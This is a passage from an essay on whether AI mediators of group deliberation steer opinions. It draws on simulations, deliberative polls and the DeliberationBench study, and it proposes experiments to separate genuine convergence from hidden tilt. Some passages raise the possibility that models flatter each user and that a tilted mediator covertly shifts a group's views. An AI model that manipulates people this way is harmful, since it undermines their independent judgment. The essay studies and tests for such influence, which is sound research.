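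The researchers also had some models answer the same survey repeatedly without any discussion. The spread for Claude Opus 5 still fell to 0.14, about as far as with discussion. The Republican agents' drift could have a similar cause, since a model may return to its usual opinions as a conversation goes on. In another test, with more strongly committed characters, Claude Opus 5's agents all kept their assigned side when alone, but 40% had left it by the end of a discussion. The results vary so much with the model and the strength of its instructions that there is little reason to expect people to behave like the agents in any one of these tests.

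### Where the straight-line model may fail

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI versions of people's paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme. The straight-line model leaves out this exaggeration. With *v* at 0.6, it would turn a mildly favorable opinion of 0.7 into a slightly weaker one. If an AI instead pushes opinions away from the middle, a small tilt could determine which way a balanced group goes.

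The simulations on Twitter's network may show something like this. The straight-line formula predicts the largest shift when a population starts furthest from *v*, but in the simulations the shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the slightly smaller side. Repeated processing also doesn't always settle at one point. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts that models repeatedly paraphrase or translate can diverge or fall into cycles. In the Twitter simulations, some users' opinions kept changing even after the average had settled.

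Stubbornness probably varies between people and over time. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually reported no change of view, which suggests that many people are far more stubborn than the 0.3 in the example. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a version in which people became less stubborn as the opinions around them moved away from their own, and used the AI less as their own opinions became stronger. The drop in stubbornness made the shift toward the AI's bias smaller, and the drop in AI use made it larger. The main simulations found the opposite in both cases, so the simple formula is evidently a poor guide once people adapt.

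Even that version leaves out backlash, because disagreement in it can only make people less stubborn. Real people sometimes move the other way, as some Trump supporters did after talking to models that favored Biden. Backlash would shrink the average shift, but it could also leave a group more divided.

The people in the model also never learn anything about the AI. If members of a group knew that its drafts on housing were usually 0.03 too favorable to new building, they could correct for that and the tilt would accumulate much less, but someone would have to measure it for them. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who come to trust a mediator may give its drafts more weight each time. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that finding out how much of the predicted amplification happens would take a large study of users on a real platform.

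## How to tell genuine convergence from steering

If a group drifts left after working with an AI mediator, the mediator may have steered it, but groups also drift without AI. The best-documented cases come from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what people would think about an issue if they had time to study it. The organizers survey a representative sample, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question opposing experts. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the organizers repeat the survey at the end.

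The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* summarizes a poll from September 2019, when 523 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend. The table gives the share who supported some of the proposals and roughly classifies each shift by the usual standards of American politics.

| Proposal | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees resettled in the US | 37% | 22% | Left |
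| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 45% | 25% | Left |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 35% | 25% | Left |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% | 39% | Right |
| Enroll everyone in a more generous Medicare | 48% | 40% | Right |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 43% | 13% | Right |

The immigration shifts in the summary all went left, although no AI model was involved. A control group of 844 people who only answered the surveys hardly changed. If an AI-mediated assembly had discussed only immigration and moved as far left as these participants did, many people would have blamed a left-leaning model.

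Drift also occurs in much shorter discussions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, groups of three discussed one of three policies by text. Some members had prepared with a chatbot, some had written down their thoughts alone, and some had watched an unrelated video. On average, people moved about a third of a point on a seven-point scale against work requirements for Medicaid, and just as far against live facial recognition by police. The direction of change didn't differ between the three conditions. If everyone had prepared with the chatbot, the drift could easily have been mistaken for steering.

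### Why agreement settles little

Members of a group can move closer together while the whole group shifts in one direction, with or without AI. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans' average support for cutting refugee numbers fell from 7.05 to 4.72 on a scale from 0 to 10, while Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The parties ended 1.42 points closer together, and both had moved left. A slanted mediator could produce the same pattern, so greater agreement doesn't rule out steering.

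Some convergence may not come from discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied a 2022 deliberative poll on the metaverse, in which 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated and another 6,101 only took the survey twice. In the second group, the variance of opinions fell on 69 of the 71 questions, typically by 6.8%. Among those who deliberated, it typically fell by 4.0%, and it rose on 28 questions. Researchers who survey people before and after mediation, with no control group, would count any convergence from answering twice as an effect of the mediation.

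Goyal and colleagues propose checking whether people's opinions change order. They use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people who keep their relative order minus the share who swap. Five neighbors make ten pairs. If all five move one point toward closing their street, no pair swaps and tau is 1. If the strongest opponent becomes the strongest supporter and the others stay put, four pairs swap and tau is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

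In the 2022 poll, the median tau was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for those who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling may reflect people really reconsidering their views. But a slanted draft could also cause reshuffling by persuading some people and not others, and tau doesn't distinguish this from persuasion by other members. Tau is more useful for detecting a nudge that shifts everyone equally, although a good argument that everyone accepts could do that too.

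Human discussion doesn't typically produce strong convergence. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found only faint signs of members' views becoming more alike. A mediator that reliably makes views converge is probably doing something that ordinary discussion doesn't, but it could be good drafting rather than steering.

### DeliberationBench

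*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge AI influence. People who disagree about which way opinion should move might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to move it. If talking to a model shifts people's views in the same directions as a poll did, that is some reason to think the model's influence is acceptable.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel.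 In the policy discussions, the model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker.

The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said afterwards that their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction. Some of that movement surely occurred because people don't answer the same question consistently when asked twice.

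For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after talking to a model with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). They found no evidence of a correlation in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. But the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its average shifts were noisier and a real correlation would have been harder to find.

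Unlike in the polls, polarization did not fall after participants talked to a model. The standard deviation of opinions, which measures how widely they spread, rose by about 0.1, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly changed (+0.03, p = 0.71), though it had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls.

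Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would. They didn't test this, but it would matter for mediation because a chatbot can flatter a supporter and an opponent in separate conversations, while a mediator has to give both the same draft.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than most of the others. The researchers found a significant difference between models on one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests. However, the discussion condition had only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so a comparison of two models on one topic would often miss a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than most persuasion effects in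 this field. And if the models do have similar effects, it may be because they share a lean.

### How far the polls can vouch for a model

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models influence people in broadly the same direction as deliberation, though perhaps in a different way. They treat this as initial evidence in the models' favor and warn developers not to train models to match the polls. In the abstract, they go further and suggest that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects", meaning that the models improve people's beliefs, but the correlation is not enough evidence for that.

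A model's shifts can correlate strongly with a poll's even if the model is slanted. Suppose a poll lowers support for one left-wing and one right-wing proposal by a point, and raises support for another of each by a point. A model has half the poll's effect on each proposal, but also adds 0.3 points of support to everything left-wing and takes 0.3 from everything right-wing. The left-wing proposals move by −0.2 and +0.8, and the right-wing ones by −0.8 and +0.2. The correlation with the poll is still 0.86. Comparing the model's average shift with the poll's on each side would reveal the slant, and the published data should allow it.

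The polls may have a slant of their own. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) had coders rate a different set of 65 survey statements from earlier deliberative polls on several political values. They then checked which values went with rising support. Whether a statement leaned left or right made no difference (correlation 0.02). Support tended to rise for cosmopolitan statements, which favor cooperation across borders (0.21), and possibly for egalitarian ones (0.17).

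Gastil and colleagues also report a shift toward collectivist views, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements would have a one-tailed p-value of about 0.19, not the roughly 0.09 they give. They had data only on statements where opinion had changed significantly, so all of these results are tentative. Still, if a poll's emphasis on the common good makes people more cosmopolitan, a model with the same tendency would score well when compared with that poll.

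As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, a poll's participants and a chatbot's users can change their opinions in the same direction without having the same reason. The participants may have been persuaded by a neighbor's experience, and the users by a fluent summary. Both groups may also have encountered the same expert opinion, since models are trained on the kind of policy writing that goes into briefing booklets.

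Two features of the benchmark limit how far its results apply to mediators. The conversations were one to one, so nobody read a text presented as a group's view. The researchers also left out immigration and other issues on which the facts had changed since the last poll, and those are often the issues on which people most want a neutral mediator. They add that a mismatch with a poll may sometimes mean the model has improved on it. They would worry more about a mismatch that benefits the model's maker, which is sensible given that so many of the proposals are about regulating chatbots.

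### Comparing the available tests

No single test separates genuine convergence from steering, because each leaves at least one explanation standing.

| Test | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members read each other's opinions without a mediator | Writing, reading and answering twice caused the whole shift | Whether any shared statement would have done the same |
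| A person writes the group statement | Any shared statement would have caused the shift | The person's own lean |
| Different models work on the same opinions | All models produce the same result | Which model is tilted, if they differ |
| Mediators have opposite leans | Tilted drafts don't affect people | Whether the ordinary mediator is tilted |
| The mediator gets the same opinions with the sides reversed | The draft only exaggerates the majority | Whether the tilt moves anyone |
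| People from both sides rate the draft | Both sides find the draft equally fair | Omissions that the raters can't see |
| Members answer again after some weeks | The shift was only momentary | Whether learning or steering made it last |

A comparison group without a mediator is informative only if the study shows which way opinions moved. The agreement index that Tessler and colleagues used doesn't show direction, but the self-reflection experiment does. Its designers take the equal overall change across conditions as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. That inference is reasonable for ruling out a large effect, but they chose a sample size to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations in discussion quality, and steering could be weaker than that.

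Human mediators also have political leanings, so using several with different views would let those leanings partly cancel and would show how much the result depends on who mediates. Swapping models is easier, since researchers can run the same opinions through ten models before recruiting anyone. If the drafts differ, at least some are tilted relative to the others, but models that produce matching drafts may still share a tilt. Parisi and colleagues swapped models in live groups in the first of their charity experiments, but groups that work with several models in turn may carry opinions over from one round to the next.

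Assigning a chatbot's lean is the most direct way to test whether that lean moves people, but it has to point in the same direction for every participant. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gave 83 people a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or stayed balanced. With the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% with the balanced one. This shows that people respond to what a chatbot argues. But a chatbot that disagrees with everyone could lower support among supporters and raise it among opponents, leaving the average unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about drift. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) likewise tailored its chatbot's party and stance to each participant.

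Reversing the sides needs no participants and can separate two faults that look alike in a single draft. Suppose five neighbors' views on closing their street are at 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, an average of 5.4. The researchers rewrite each opinion as its opposite, which gives 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 2.6. If the mediator's drafts land at *s* and *r*, then

tilt = (*s* + *r* − 8) / 2

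because the positions of two even-handed drafts would add up to 8, twice the midpoint of the scale. Drafts at 5.9 and 2.7 give a tilt of 0.3 toward closure. The drafts are also 3.2 points apart, while the averages of the opinions are only 2.8 apart, so the mediator exaggerated the majority by 0.2 in each case. The awkward part is writing the opposites. A father whose son was nearly hit by a van has no obvious counterpart on the other side, and a mediator that gives his story extra weight may be right to.

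Ratings from both sides, as in Stray's standard of maximum equal approval, work better if the raters read the original opinions first, because otherwise they can't tell what the draft left out. Follow-up surveys can show whether a shift in opinion lasts. A shift that disappears in a month probably didn't come from deep reconsideration, although people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

### One decisive experiment

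Combining several of these tests would show whether a particular mediator steers groups on a particular question. Every group would discuss the same question, such as closing the town center to cars, so that a drift couldn't hide in an average over unrelated topics. Participants would rate the proposal from 1 to 7 and write down their opinions. A few days later they would meet in politically mixed groups of five, and the researchers would assign each group at random to one of four arms:

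- an ordinary arm, with the mediator's drafts as they come
- a corrected arm, with the same drafts edited until raters from both sides place them at the group's average opinion
- an arm with drafts one point more favorable to the proposal than the corrected ones
- an arm with drafts one point less favorable

The few days' delay leaves time to edit all the drafts, which should be equally long and polished so that they differ mainly in position. Members would read them, choose one and rate the proposal again, then rate it once more a month later. The researchers would also record the chosen draft's position, because a group can adopt a slanted statement without anyone changing their mind.

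The main comparison is between the ordinary and corrected arms. If opinions move further toward the proposal with the ordinary drafts, the mediator's tilt caused the difference. The two deliberately tilted arms help interpret the result if that comparison shows no difference. If even a full point of tilt has no effect, people in this setting may be ignoring the drafts, and the lack of a difference would be little evidence about the mediator.

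How many people this takes depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. Take 0.3 points, about the size of the drift in the self-reflection experiment, and suppose that individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 1.2. The number of people needed in each arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.3² ≈ 251

The 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The 2 accounts for uncertainty in both arms' averages. The ratio of 1.2 to 0.3 matters most because it is squared, so halving the shift to 0.15 would quadruple the required sample.

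This formula treats the participants as independent, which members of the same group aren't. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in changes that lies between groups rather than within them. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

which gives about 351 people, or just over 70 groups, in each arm. Four arms would need about 1,400 people, far fewer than took part in the Habermas Machine experiments. But 0.1 may be optimistic for a process designed to bring members together. At 0.3 the factor is 2.2, and each arm needs about 552 people.

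An ordinary tilt may also cause a shift smaller than 0.3. GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events moved readers by 0.14 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,120 people in each arm, even with the lower correlation.

The tilted arms allow a more precise estimate of small effects. Suppose the drafts in the favorable and unfavorable arms differ by two points in tilt, and opinions end up 0.6 points apart. Each point of tilt then moves opinions by 0.3 points. If the ordinary drafts have a tilt of 0.4, they should move opinions by about 0.12 points. With 351 people per arm, the 95% interval around that estimate is roughly ±0.04, compared with ±0.21 for the direct comparison. The estimate assumes that a tilt's effect is proportional to its size, that deliberate tilts resemble accidental ones and that the researchers have measured the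 0.4 accurately. The direct comparison should stay the main test because it doesn't rely on the first two assumptions.

### Competing definitions of steering

Even a clear result wouldn't end the argument, because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

On one view, whether influence counts as steering depends on how it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Stray similarly argues that if voters move toward Biden after talking to a chatbot, that alone doesn't prove bias. The shift may be legitimate if good arguments caused it, but not if the chatbot left out key information.

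This seems right in principle, but the causes are hard to observe, and human deliberation also mixes right and wrong ones. *Change for the Better* tested whether opinions in human deliberation change in the ways that deliberative theory approves of, and found substantial but qualified support. In another deliberative poll, on political and economic reform, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved toward whichever side their members spoke up for more. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, which suggests that reasons mattered. But it also held for people who said nothing, some of whom may have simply conformed. The data are observational, so people's prior opinions may partly explain both results. If ordinary conformity counts as a wrong causal route, few human assemblies would meet this standard.

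A second view is that the problem is secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous manipulation as influence that people don't fully realize is shaping their judgment. On this view, influence counts as steering if participants would reject its direction once they knew about it. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups about the mediator's tilt after the vote and letting them vote again.

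People may judge the direction of a tilt by their own politics. Supporters of closure might accept a tilt toward closure, while opponents might reject a draft that was only slightly off. It would be fairer to ask everyone beforehand, when they don't know which way the mediator leans. Few people would probably agree to be secretly pushed in a direction they didn't know.

On the third view, steering is any departure from what a neutral mediator would have produced, however it comes about and whether or not anyone minds. This is the easiest definition to use in an experiment and the closest to the one used here, but it needs a neutral mediator to compare with. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that there can't be one, because a moderate position is still political and doing nothing favors whoever is already stronger. They add that neutrality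 is hard to establish, whether judged by consequences, which are uncertain, or by intentions, which nobody else can fully know.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing or presenting every reasonable view. Others apply to a whole system, such as publishing its known biases, or to the whole market, such as having many models with different leans. The closest to the reversed-opinions test is uniform neutrality, which means treating similar requests alike, whoever makes them and whichever side they concern. They point out that a system can be uniform and still give biased answers.

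The argument is strong against claims that a chatbot is perfectly neutral. It is weaker in mediation, because a mediator needs to represent five people rather than find the center of politics, and their opinions provide a baseline. Someone still has to decide whether to aim for their average or their median, and how much weight to give strength of feeling, but an organizer can announce those choices in advance and members can object to them. Comparing two mediators requires even less agreement. If the same groups would end up half a point apart under different mediators, the choice of mediator matters wherever the neutral point is.

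### When the lean matches the evidence

The definitions conflict most clearly when a tilted model happens to be right. Suppose trials in similar towns found that closing streets to cars sharply reduced injuries, but none of the five neighbors knows this. The model is tilted toward closure because it was trained on those trials, and its draft moves the group's average from 4 to 5.

The model steered the neighbors by the neutral-mediator standard, but whether it did so by the causal standard depends on the draft. If the draft described the trials and the neighbors found them convincing, they learned something, but if it only made closure sound more attractive, they reached a well-supported conclusion without a good reason to believe it. If they found out about the tilt, they might be grateful for the evidence and still annoyed that the model had presented it as their own opinion.

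That last reaction seems justified to me. As a general rule, I think a mediator's statement of the members' views should not include evidence that no member raised.

Factual information can go in a briefing, with its source, before anyone writes an opinion, as in a deliberative poll. Members can then question it. People do learn from such material. In the 2019 poll, participants' scores on a short factual quiz rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point.

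The experiment could do the same by having every group in every arm read about the trials first. A difference between the ordinary and corrected drafts could then no longer come from the mediator being the only source of that evidence, and any extra movement toward closure would more likely come from how the draft presented the neighbors' views. The same model might lean just as firmly on a question where the evidence points the other way, and a group that reads only its drafts could not tell the two cases apart.
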